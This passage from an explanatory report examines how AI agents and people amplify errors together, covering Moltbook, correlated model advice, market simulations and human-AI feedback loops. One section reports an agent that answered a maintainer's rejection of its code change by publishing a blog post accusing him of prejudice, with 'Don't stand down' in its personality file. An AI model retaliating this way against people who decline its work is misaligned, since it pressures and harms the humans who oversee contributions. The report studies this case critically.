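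Publicity could raise the price, and the price gave journalists more to report. The forum had been open for only about three days when the rally made the news, so the buying did not simply follow press coverage.

By contrast, little seems to have spread between agents inside the forum. Li found that about 91% of the content on the six themes appeared in new posts rather than replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of discussions no reply received a reply, and that 97.3% of comments got no upvotes. Agents could still have copied one another in new posts, so these figures don't rule out spread. But the stories would probably have stayed on the site if people hadn't taken screenshots, written articles and traded tokens.

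People therefore amplified the effect of the posts, but whether they amplified a failure by agents depends on who wrote the posts. When a person wrote the post, shared the screenshot and sold the token, the agents mainly made the story sound remarkable.

### Spread between two groups

An item that would die out both among agents alone and among people alone can keep spreading when the two groups are in contact. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates from Moltbook.

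Suppose each agent that passes on an item leads 0.6 more agents, on average, to do the same. If 100 agents start, 60 follow, then 36, then about 22, and the item fades. It fades faster among people if each person leads only 0.5 more people to pass it on. Now suppose the two groups interact. Each agent also leads 0.6 people to share the item, perhaps by posting something worth a screenshot. Each person also leads 0.5 agents to share it, perhaps by asking their own agent to write about what they just saw.

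| Round | Agents without people | Agents with people present | People | Agents and people together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 2 | 36 | 66 | 66 | 132 |
| 3 | 21.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 145.2 |

From the first round on, each round is 10% larger than the one before. In general, let *a* be the rate among agents, *h* the rate among people, and *c* the product of the two cross-group rates (here 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). The growth factor per round, once the pattern has settled, is

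½ [*a* + *h* + √((*a* − *h*)² + 4*c*)]

With 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, this comes to 1.10. The item keeps spreading whenever the factor is above 1.

The two cross-group rates matter only as a product because an item that leaves the agents has to come back to them to keep the process going. One agent sets off a chain that includes 2.5 agents in total (1 ÷ 0.4), and one person sets off a chain of 2 people (1 ÷ 0.5). With a cross-group product of 0.3, a full trip from agents to people and back multiplies the number of chains among agents by 2.5 × 2 × 0.3, or 1.5. If the product were below 0.2, each trip would start fewer chains than the last and the item would die out.

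An item can still reach a large audience even if people never pass it back to agents. In that case, if each agent led three people to share a post, 100 agents would set off sharing by 250 agents and 1,500 people before it faded. Moltbook may have worked like this. The share of posts about consciousness fell from 10.2% to 4.0% after owners had to reconnect their agents. The drop would fit a loop in which people kept feeding the theme back to the forum, but it would also fit a novelty wearing off.

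By the same formula, people can reduce spread. Suppose that in a group made up only of agents, each agent leads 1.2 others to pass the item on, so each round is 20% larger than the last. If people then replace half the agents, each remaining agent has half as many agents to reach, and the rate among agents falls to 0.6. Suppose also that the people are cautious, so that each agent leads only 0.2 people to share the item, and each person leads 0.2 people and 0.2 agents to share it. The cross-product is then 0.04, the growth factor falls to 0.68, and each round is about a third smaller than the last.

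This comparison replaces agents with people, whereas the earlier example added a human audience and let the agents keep all their contacts. Replacing agents helps only if the people are less inclined to pass things on. In this model, adding people can never lower the growth factor, because the agents still reach one another, and even very cautious people raise it a little. Added people can dampen the spread only by doing something the model leaves out, such as correcting the item or stopping the agents.

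The model also uses fixed averages. Real audiences run out, and one share by someone like Karpathy can matter more than thousands of others.

### An agent's attack on a programmer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the change because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

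In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh, the agent's target, estimates that about a quarter of the comments he came across took the agent's side. These comments usually appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's post instead of to his own account or the full discussion. People who click on a particular link may be inclined to agree with it, so this pattern doesn't show that reading more would have changed their minds.

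Journalists spread a separate set of AI-made claims. On Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica ran an article about the dispute that quoted sentences Shambaugh had never written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Benj Edwards, one of the article's two writers, said he was ill and in a hurry and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog for a direct quotation. The invented quotes had nothing to do with the agent that attacked Shambaugh, so false material about the same person had come from two AI systems within days, and a news site had given some of it more authority.

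Speculators also appeared in this case. Shambaugh writes that someone created a RATHBUN token within an hour or two of the story taking off on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He suspects it was outsiders who saw an opportunity.

The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. But the operator had told the agent to answer comments without asking, and the agent's personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down". Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

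To support the last possibility, Shambaugh cited Li's study as estimating that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans posing as bots. Li's figure was actually the share of frequent posters whose accounts had irregular timing, and the owners of those accounts might have prompted real agents. A claim can thus become stronger as people repeat it, even when they are careful and don't mean to mislead.

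The case doesn't show whether people share falsehoods more readily when an AI has written them. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same false claim written by an AI and by a person, with and without a label naming the author, and compare how many shared it. The Twitter study mentioned earlier measured people's preference for false stories over true ones, which is a different comparison.

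AI could increase the total number of falsehoods shared even if people treat its falsehoods like any others. Shambaugh's main worry is that one person with a hundred agents could attack thousands of people. In the model, having more agents post at the start doesn't change the growth factor, but it increases the total proportionally. If each post leads to an average of 0.6 more in the next round, 100 initial posts lead to 250 in all, and 10,000 lead to 25,000.

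### What correction achieves

A correction can stop an item from spreading without reaching everyone. In the example with a growth factor of 1.10, suppose a correction dissuades a fraction *f* of the people who would have passed the item on. The factor becomes 1.10 − 0.5*f*, which falls below 1 once *f* exceeds 20%. The item would therefore fade even if almost four in five of those people ignored the correction, though it would still reach some new people as it faded.

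Ars Technica corrected the error quickly. It removed the article later the same Friday and admitted in its *Editor's Note* (2026), dated that Sunday, that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. This speed depended on unusual circumstances. The person misquoted was following the coverage, could tell at once that the words weren't his, and had a large audience for his complaint. Removing the article cut off the main source of the quotes but could not inform readers who had already seen them. Nobody measured how many of those readers learned of the retraction.

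The agent's own post was harder to deal with. The agent later published an apology, but left the attack online. The accusation of prejudice was an interpretation of a real decision, so nobody could show that it was invented, as they could with a fabricated quote. People who wanted to judge it had to read the whole exchange, which takes much longer than sharing a link.

People began to doubt the Moltbook screenshots within days, and Platformer judged the scepticism appropriate, but the token rally had already happened. Speculators who bought early could keep their gains even if every later reader learned that the posts were fake, so a correction that arrives after the trading protects only people who have not yet bought. A rumour that led people to withdraw money from a bank would cause the same problem.

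Agents on the forum did little correcting of their own. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes on posts and more than 3.1 million upvotes. Downvotes made up about 0.6% of the total, compared with the usual 10% to 20% on Reddit. A program that classified how comments related to the posts they answered found disagreement in only 0.01% of cases. The lack of correction may reflect the agents' instructions more than their judgement. Voting was at first only a suggestion in Moltbook's documents, and agents mostly ignored suggestions until the site added them to the checklist that every agent followed.

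People who run a site like Moltbook can correct agents' behaviour more effectively by changing the site's instructions and limits than by arguing with individual posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced sudden changes in the agents' behaviour to changes in the instructions and limits that Moltbook set. After Moltbook redesigned its checklist in March, daily posts fell by half. In the model, such a change lowers the rate at which agents pass things to one another and to people. It does not affect screenshots that have already left the site.

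## What happens when many people follow advice from similar models?

People can make the same mistake at the same time without communicating. If thousands of investors privately ask AI assistants whether to sell a falling share, and the assistants run on the same or similar models, many investors may get the same wrong answer. Advice is correlated when its errors tend to coincide. The main reason to expect people to steady a group of agents is that people disagree with one another, and correlated advice may reduce that disagreement.

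The damage depends on how closely people follow the advice. Over-reliance means following AI output more than its accuracy warrants. If someone would be right 60% of the time alone and the system is right 75% of the time, following it is not over-reliance just because it was wrong once.

One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip checking most often when they have a lot to attend to. Language models may make this worse, because their fluent explanations make their advice more credible.

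### When several assistants agree

A cautious person might ask a second assistant the same question. If the two assistants agree, the strength of that evidence depends on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

Suppose two assistants each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on about 56% of questions and both are wrong on about 6%, so they are right 90% of the time when they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are right on 67.5% of questions and both are wrong on 17.5%, so they are right only 79% of the time when they agree. Agreement from the second assistant then raises the chance that the answer is right by four percentage points instead of 15.

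Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss for nine models from seven model families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine opinions carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost always. Unanimity was still a useful sign, though far from proof, because a majority vote of the panel was right on only 72% of all items.

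Taking a vote can be worse than asking one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. However, a person seeking advice may not know which model is best.

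Agreement is more informative when a question has many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that in open-ended reasoning, wrong answers can be spread over many values while correct ones match. Agreement between two assistants is therefore more convincing when both give the same long number than when both recommend selling.

### The error of a crowd that takes advice

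Suppose each person in a crowd estimates the value of a share by combining advice, with weight *w*, and a private judgement, with weight 1 − *w*. Someone who first guesses $100, is advised $200 and settles on $150 has used a weight of 0.5. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this "weight of advice" as one of the standard measures in experiments on reliance.

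If person *i* receives advice with error *aᵢ* and has a private error *bᵢ*, the error of the combined estimate is *waᵢ* + (1 − *w*)*bᵢ*. Assume that all errors average zero over many occasions and have the same variance, σ² (the average squared error). Private errors are independent of one another and of the advice, while the advice errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The average estimate of *N* people then has an error variance of

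*w*²σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*] + (1 − *w*)²σ²/*N*

The terms divided by *N* shrink as the crowd grows, because individual errors cancel out. In a large crowd, only *w*²ρσ² remains. The following values use a correlation of 0.6.

| Weight on advice | Error variance of a large crowd |
|---|---|
| 0 (people judge independently) | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.04σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.15σ² |
| 0.75 | 0.34σ² |
| 1 (agents act alone, or people copy them exactly) | 0.6σ² |

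Over-reliance therefore makes a human crowd worse, but in this model never worse than agents acting alone, because even people who copy the advice exactly perform the same as the agents.

That comparison replaces agents with people. The result is different when people join the agents instead. Suppose 1,000 agents trade on their own estimates, and 1,000 people with a weight of 0.5 join them and make trades of the same size. The people add about half as much mistaken trading as the agents already produce. The total push on the price is therefore 50% larger, even though the average error per participant falls by a quarter.

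The formula also shows that advice can make a group's average estimate worse even when no one over-relies on it. A person whose judgement is as accurate as the advice does best by weighting the two equally, which halves the variance of their own error. Compared with ignoring the advice, if everyone does this, the average estimate improves in groups of up to four people but gets worse in groups of five or more. In a large group, people's own errors would have cancelled out without the advice, but the error shared across the advice remains.

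At a weight of 0.5, an advised crowd's typical error is half that of the same number of agents. For the crowd to do worse than the agents, people would have to more than double their response, by imitating one another or betting larger amounts, or they would have to share a mistake of their own, so that their private errors were not independent.

### How similar are models' errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' errors. In one set of multiple-choice results, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, covering 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

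These are rates of agreement, not the correlation ρ in the formula. A third test by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring ρ. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. The models' differences from the researchers' ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This could overstate how often models err together, because a mistake in the researchers' rating would count as an error shared by every model.

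In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) avoided that problem by asking 15 models to estimate quantities with known values. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models and at 0.91 between runs of the same model. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. Independent answers with no shared bias on each question would have reduced it by at least 74%. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the reference values as possibly wrong, too few to explain the correlation. However, they used fairly small models with reasoning modes switched off.

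Other tests found lower correlations. Guneet Kohli found 0.39, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges carried as much information as 3.51 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of about 0.2. So 0.6 is near the top of the range. With a correlation of 0.2 and a weight of 0.5, the crowd's error variance would be 0.05σ² instead of 0.15σ².

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors only slightly. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs from different companies, by two percentage points in the smaller set and seven in the larger. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of those that remain.

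Kim and colleagues also simulated the possible effect on job applicants. When 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the models' rankings had been unrelated, almost nobody would have been left out. The harm falls on applicants whom the models wrongly reject together, so the 20% figure is not a pure measure of harm. Even 20 employers who all judged perfectly would reject the same unsuitable people.

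### How closely do people follow AI advice?

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether people treat agreement among AI advisers as strong evidence. Participants made 50 predictions about a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave an initial answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each correct 70% of the time, with explanations written by the language model GPT-4o.

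The table compares how people reacted when their three advisers all agreed and when the advisers split two to one. The first two columns of results show how often people dropped an answer that contradicted the majority. The last two show how often they kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong.

| Prediction | Switched, all three agree | Switched, two of three agree | Kept correct answer, all three agree | Kept correct answer, two of three agree |
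|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

A unanimous panel thus led people to abandon many correct judgements. People were not necessarily wrong to give it more weight, though. In the income task, those who initially disagreed with the majority ended up right slightly more often when the panel was unanimous (57%) than when it was split (51%). There was no detectable difference in the other tasks.

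Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, removed this ambiguity by making agreement uninformative. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. They chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

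Showing people the separate verdicts made them follow correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The statistical evidence for the second change is weaker. Participants were reassured when the two verdicts agreed, but seeing them disagree did not change their behaviour.

Yet these participants would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the AI's verdict. Their final answers were right between 62% and 67% of the time, depending on the group, and they rejected correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. But if they had always accepted the verdict, they would all have been wrong about the same cars, the ones the AI misjudged. In the study, about 39% of the decisions on those cars went against the AI. A designer who wants individuals to be accurate would therefore encourage people to follow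 this system more, but a regulator worried about shared mistakes might not.

People may also like AI advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody, and the amounts they gave did not differ between the groups. When the researchers gave the model the same decision, it donated the full £97 in all 20 trials. A simulation with the model in place of the participants would therefore have shown identical donations. People may defer more on questions of fact than on donations, which depend on values.

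None of these experiments measured whether advice made the participants' errors more alike. Researchers could test this by giving some groups no advice, some groups advice from a single model and others advice from a variety of models, then comparing the error of each group's average answer.

### Advice can correct errors people share

The crowd formula makes advice look bad because it assumes that people's private errors are independent. Under that assumption, a large crowd without advice has no error, so advice can only make it worse. But real people share errors too. When Guneet Kohli applied the same measure to human annotators, their panels carried as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent people. In a group of nine, that corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.07 to 0.15, which is lower than among the models but not zero.

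Some situations produce much larger shared errors. When a false report of a tariff pause moved share prices in April 2025, many people believed it at once. An assistant that told them the report was unconfirmed could have reduced the error.

Suppose people also share an error, with variance *H*, that is unrelated to the models' shared error. A large crowd's error variance is then *w*²ρσ² + (1 − *w*)²*H*. If ρσ² and *H* are both 0.6σ², people alone and agents alone do equally badly, but a crowd that gives half weight to advice has a variance of 0.3σ². The two shared errors partly cancel, so in this case even widespread reliance on similar models improves the result.

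If people share errors, an advised crowd can also do worse than the agents, but at a weight of 0.5 this requires *H* to exceed 1.8σ², three times the models' shared error. The risk is greater if people and models make the same mistakes, which seems possible because models learn from what people write. Their errors then no longer cancel, and the crowd does worse than the agents whenever people's shared error is larger than the models'.

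In an experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, people with three advisers usually became more accurate after seeing the advice. In the income task, they reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for people with one adviser, while five advisers brought no further gain. However, the researchers deliberately chose advisers that differed on individual cases. Three language models with highly correlated errors might improve accuracy less.

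### Do investors who use AI trade alike?

Investors are a natural test case because shared mistakes can move prices. The evidence that they use AI comes mainly from surveys. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Saurabh Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey by the financial website Investing.com in which 62% of 938 US investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions. Only 22% used them to assist with portfolio decisions. The survey doesn't show what the tools' recommendations were, whether investors followed them, or whether their trades coincided.

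Some evidence comes from actual holdings, but it concerns professionals. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) analysed filings by 10,957 US institutional investors from 2013 to 2024. Returns among the investors they classed as AI-driven were about as spread out in periods of stress as in calm ones, while the spread among the others was 41% larger under stress. This would fit with AI-driven investors erring together in all conditions, but Meng and Chen note that quarterly data and a small number of crises make it a weak test.

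They also estimate a similarity of 0.60 between AI-driven investors' signals. In their model, this number is the weight on a common source of error, not the ρ used above. If common and individual errors are equally large, the correlation between two investors' errors is the square of that weight, or 0.36.

### Simulated traders

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) is the study most directly concerned with similar models in markets, but it includes no human participants. The researchers first asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 invented situations. They then removed the part of each response that reflected the gap between the share's price and its true value. What remained was more similar among more capable models. About half the variance in a single model's remainder was shared across models, and adding more models would not remove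 this shared part.

Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers does not address the main source of the correlation, since models from the same provider were not detectably more alike than models from different providers. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' much larger dataset, in which company effects were small. The finding is weak evidence on its own, because seven models make only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. The remainder is also not necessarily error, since it includes sensible responses to things like analysts' views.

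The researchers then let models trade a single share in a simulated market, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the share's true value as they replaced more of the random traders with language models. The models' similar behaviour helped here because they had accurate information and all pushed the price towards that value.

The result reversed when every model received false commentary. In each round, eight messages claimed that the value shown to the traders was 25–30% too high and told them to trade on a lower value. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all the models had always done so with neutral commentary.

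This shows how shared false information can turn a stabilising group of agents into a harmful one. It gives little evidence about whether people would have done better, because the experiment compared the agents with random traders, who were designed to ignore the news. Human traders might have believed the same messages. Each simulated market also contained only one language model at a time, so the experiment did not test whether mixing providers would have helped.

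In their appendix, Ross and colleagues explain that different models in the simulated market behaved alike mainly because all the agents started with identical portfolios, and so ran out of cash or shares at similar moments, rather than because of the models' reasoning. Adding more providers would not remove this cause, but it is absent among real investors, who start with different holdings.

### Would more providers make advice safer?

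Saurabh Kohli's simulation is closer to the situation of ordinary investors. Each client has an agent that forms a view of the market, checks the portfolio's risk and trades. If clients are split among AI providers as chatbot use was in September 2026, when one provider had about 80% of worldwide use, the agents' views are equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients there are. Splitting clients equally among many providers raises this only to 3.5. The calculation uses Ross and colleagues' figure for the correlation between models, so it does not independently confirm their result.

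The market-wide sell-offs in the simulation happened because many agents applied similar automatic rules at the same time. These rules reduced risk when prices became volatile or a client had lost a certain amount. The agents' shared views mostly led them to move money from one stock to another, and did not cause the sell-offs. Spreading usage across providers changed the measure of extreme selling by 0.2%. Combining varied rules, trades spread over several days and a limit on the agents' share of trading cut it by 63%.

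Having more providers limits the damage from an error at one of them, but not from a false signal that reaches them all. A false signal that reached only the dominant provider lowered the market by about 1.05% at worst, compared with 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal providers. When the same signal reached every provider, the market fell by between 1.2% and 1.3%, whether there was a dominant provider or ten equal ones.

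People's small but important role in this simulation is to decide when to consult their agents. On a day when the market doesn't move, 10% of clients do so, compared with 55% after a move three times the usual size. Many trades therefore happen together when the market is most fragile. But the simulated clients never refuse a trade, so the model leaves out the resistance that Mishra and colleagues observed.

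The effects also depended on the kind of crisis. When Saurabh Kohli replayed real share prices with agents holding 10% of the market, the 2020 crash became 8.6 percentage points deeper. The much slower decline of 2008 became 1.5 points shallower, because the agents sold early and bought back before the lowest point. These results come from one model with many assumptions and don't estimate how AI advice has affected any real market.

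In Meng and Chen's model, as in the crowd formula, similar errors alone are not enough to cause a runaway failure. Correlated signals make prices more volatile, but losses multiply only when AI predictions feed back into the prices they are meant to forecast. Meng and Chen attribute this feedback to retraining, in which AI systems learn from prices that their own earlier predictions have moved. They estimate that this feedback would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger.

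## What happens when people and agents keep adapting to one another?

An AI system can learn from choices that its own earlier output shaped. For example, a lender might train a system on its reviewers' past decisions, show the reviewers the system's recommendations, and then train the next version on the decisions they made with its help. One-time advice can spread an error to many people, but a feedback loop like this can also amplify the error and return it to the system.

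### When a bias settles and when it grows

Suppose the lender's reviewers reject 2 percentage points more applicants from one town than the applications justify. A system trained on their decisions triples this bias to 6 points. If the reviewers then see the system's recommendations and move 20% of the way towards its bias, their own bias rises to 2.8 points. The lender trains the next version on the reviewers' new decisions.

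| Round | Reviewers' bias if they move 20% of the way | Reviewers' bias if they move 40% of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Long run | 4.0 | keeps growing until it reaches a limit |

If the system multiplies people's bias by *m*, and people move a share *s* of the way towards the system's bias, their bias levels off when *s* × *m* is below 1 and keeps growing when it is above 1. The product is 0.6 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. If the system copied the reviewers' bias exactly, that bias would stay at 2 points, however closely they followed the recommendations.

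This assumes that the reviewers return to their own 2-point tendency before each round. If what they learn from the system becomes their new starting point, each round multiplies their bias by 1 + *s*(*m* − 1), which is above 1 whenever the system exaggerates. Even the reviewers who move only 20% of the way would then go from 2 points to 2.8, 3.9 and 5.5, and their bias would never level off. Whether the bias keeps growing therefore depends on whether people follow a system only while they can see its answer or learn to judge differently.

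### Learning a bias from a classifier

Glickman and Sharot looked for this kind of learning in experiments with 1,401 people in total, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time.

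The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, half of which were more sad. It classified 65.33% of them as more sad, so the bias had grown from 3 points to 15.

The classifier enlarged people's bias because their answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers, with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time, because the best strategy when the faces don't help predict the answer is to always choose the more common answer. People's answers were right 63% of the time, and the bias of the classifier trained on them fell between these extremes.

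Another 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could change their mind. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the first answers. In practice trials without the classifier, people had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With it, 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad", and the share rose from 50.72% in the first 50 trials to 61.44% in the last 50. People gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that set, so they could not have been copying it. They must have learned to see the faces differently or to expect more sad ones.

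The researchers repeated the process with people in place of the classifier. Fifty people studied 100 of the original answers and then judged new sets. They chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not detectably different from the original group's rate. Another 50 people saw this second group's answers and chose "more sad" 51.45% of the time, compared with 50.6% during practice, so they showed no detectable learning.

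Participants might have learned less from other people than from an AI because people's answers were less biased, or because participants trusted those answers less. To separate the two explanations, Glickman and Sharot misled some participants about whether the answers came from people or an AI. The table shows how far each group's "more sad" answers rose above its practice level.

| Source of the answers people saw | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
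|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Other people | 2.5 points | 0.9 points |

Both explanations seem partly right. The label also strongly affected how often people changed an answer after a disagreement. They changed about 32% of these answers when they thought they were dealing with an AI, whether or not they were. When they thought they were dealing with a person, they changed 17% after disagreeing with the classifier and 11% after disagreeing with a real person.

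However, even people's last 50 answers were less biased than the classifier's, so people dampened its error. They amplified the error only relative to their own earlier judgments.

The experiment also stopped after one pass, so nobody trained a new classifier on the last group's answers. The classifier multiplied the original bias by about five, and people moved about 41% of the way towards it. The product is about 2, so by the rule above, the bias would grow. But neither number would stay fixed in a real loop, because the classifier's multiplication depends on how consistent its training data are, and nobody can be biased by more than 50 points on this task.

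Other tasks produced much smaller shifts. In one, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, with help from an algorithm that overstated it by about 25 percentage points. Their own estimates became about 2 points more biased, or 8% of the algorithm's bias. Fifty people who used only this algorithm, and used it for longer, shifted by about 5 points, or 20%. A bias would keep growing only if the system multiplied it by more than twelve at the first rate, or more than five at the second.

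In the same experiment, people also learned from good answers. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.03 points to 13.48, and a noisy but unbiased one produced no detectable bias. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

In a final experiment with 100 people, the researchers used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. When asked for a financial manager, it produced a white man 85% of the time. People picked a white man as the most likely manager in 32.36% of trials before seeing these images and 38.20% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the rate went from 28.42% to 27.28%.

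Glickman and Sharot replicated the dot and image results with new participants, so those results are less likely to be due to chance. They did not test how long the learned bias lasts. In the lending example, its duration could determine whether a modest bias levels off or keeps growing.

### Agreement in mixed groups

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied agents that take part in a group and can adapt to its members, whereas the classifier and the dot algorithm only displayed answers. The 24 members of each group all described the same abstract figure, made of simple shapes. In each of 40 rounds, they were paired at random and each wrote a one-sentence description in English, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more for higher scores. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model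 that can interpret images.

Consensus strength is the average similarity between all members' final sentences, as measured by a language program.

| Agents | People in the group | Consensus strength | Compared with no agents | Pairs with one person and one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.695 | – | 0% |
| 12.5% | 21 | about 0.75 | +8.0% | 23% |
| 33.3% | 16 | about 0.53 | −23.1% | 46% |
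| 50% | 12 | about 0.59 | −14.5% | 52% |
| 75% | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% | 39% |

Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to how people and agents adapt to each other. The agents shared a model, so they described the figure in similar ways from the start, and they changed their wording less than people did. In the group with only three agents, the agents seemed to move towards people's descriptions, though this is uncertain with so few agents. When agents made up 33.3% or more of the group, people moved further towards the agents than the agents moved towards them. In the middle groups, neither side moved far enough to produce a common description. The group with 75% agents settled on the agents' language of triangles and squares, whereas the group with 12.5% had talked about a sitting rabbit.

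Two further tests at 33.3% partly support this account. When the researchers instructed agents to keep their wording stable, consensus fell by another 9.6%. When they used a smaller model that could not keep its wording consistent, consensus rose to 0.725, apparently because people found it easier to converge among themselves.

The researchers also propose that people first resist the agents and later conform. The evidence for resistance comes from a questionnaire after the game. In groups with up to 50% agents, people were less willing to adopt sentences they thought an AI had written than sentences they attributed to people. In the group with 75% agents, they were more willing. These were different people in different groups, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone's resistance weakened over time. During the game, people adopted more of their partners' wording in the first 20 rounds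 than in the last 20. The reversal at 75% also comes from just six people, and people may have guessed that a sentence came from an AI because they disliked it.

Part of the dip in the middle would occur even if nobody adapted differently, because mixed pairs are most common near an even split. Suppose two members of the same kind always reach a similarity of 0.75, and a person and an agent always reach 0.50. The group average would then be 0.69 with 12.5% agents, 0.63 with 33.3%, 0.62 with 50% and 0.65 with 75%. A dip alone is therefore not a sign of disrupted adaptation, though this effect can't explain why consensus rose with 12.5% agents or why it was lowest at 33.3%.

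The number of people recruited is consistent with only one group for each share of agents. Because members of a group influence one another, even a very small p-value within these groups is weak evidence of how a second group with the same composition would turn out. Repeating the experiment could change the exact percentages and perhaps the order of the two middle groups.

How strongly a group agrees does not by itself show whether it has failed. Hemmatian and colleagues note that connected groups usually reach consensus, but that the consensus reliably matches the truth only when influence is sufficiently spread out. This game had no correct answer, since any description was acceptable if others used it. The closest thing to a harm is that people agreed less with the final description in the group with 75% agents than in the group with 12.5%.

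The experiment also had no all-agent group, so it can show what happened when agents replaced people in a human group, but not whether adding people to an all-agent group would make it better or worse.

### A task with right answers

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) included an all-agent comparison, though in pairs instead of groups. One partner described a figure and the other had to pick it out from a grid of ten, so a misunderstanding led to a wrong choice. The partners swapped roles after every turn and learned whether the choice was right.

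| Pair | Correct in first 10 turns | Correct in last 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |
| One person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |

Pairs of one person and one agent were much less accurate than pairs of two people or two agents. People soon shortened their descriptions to a few words, such as the name of a similar-looking object. GPT-5 listed shapes at length, and its messages to another copy of itself barely shortened, from 58 words to 56. When paired with a person, it was no more likely to reuse a description that had worked than one that had failed.

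Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use short comparisons, as people do. Mixed pairs became more accurate but remained well below pairs of people, even though their messages were now about as short. The researchers suggest that people and models interpret the figures differently, which would be harder to correct than a difference in style.

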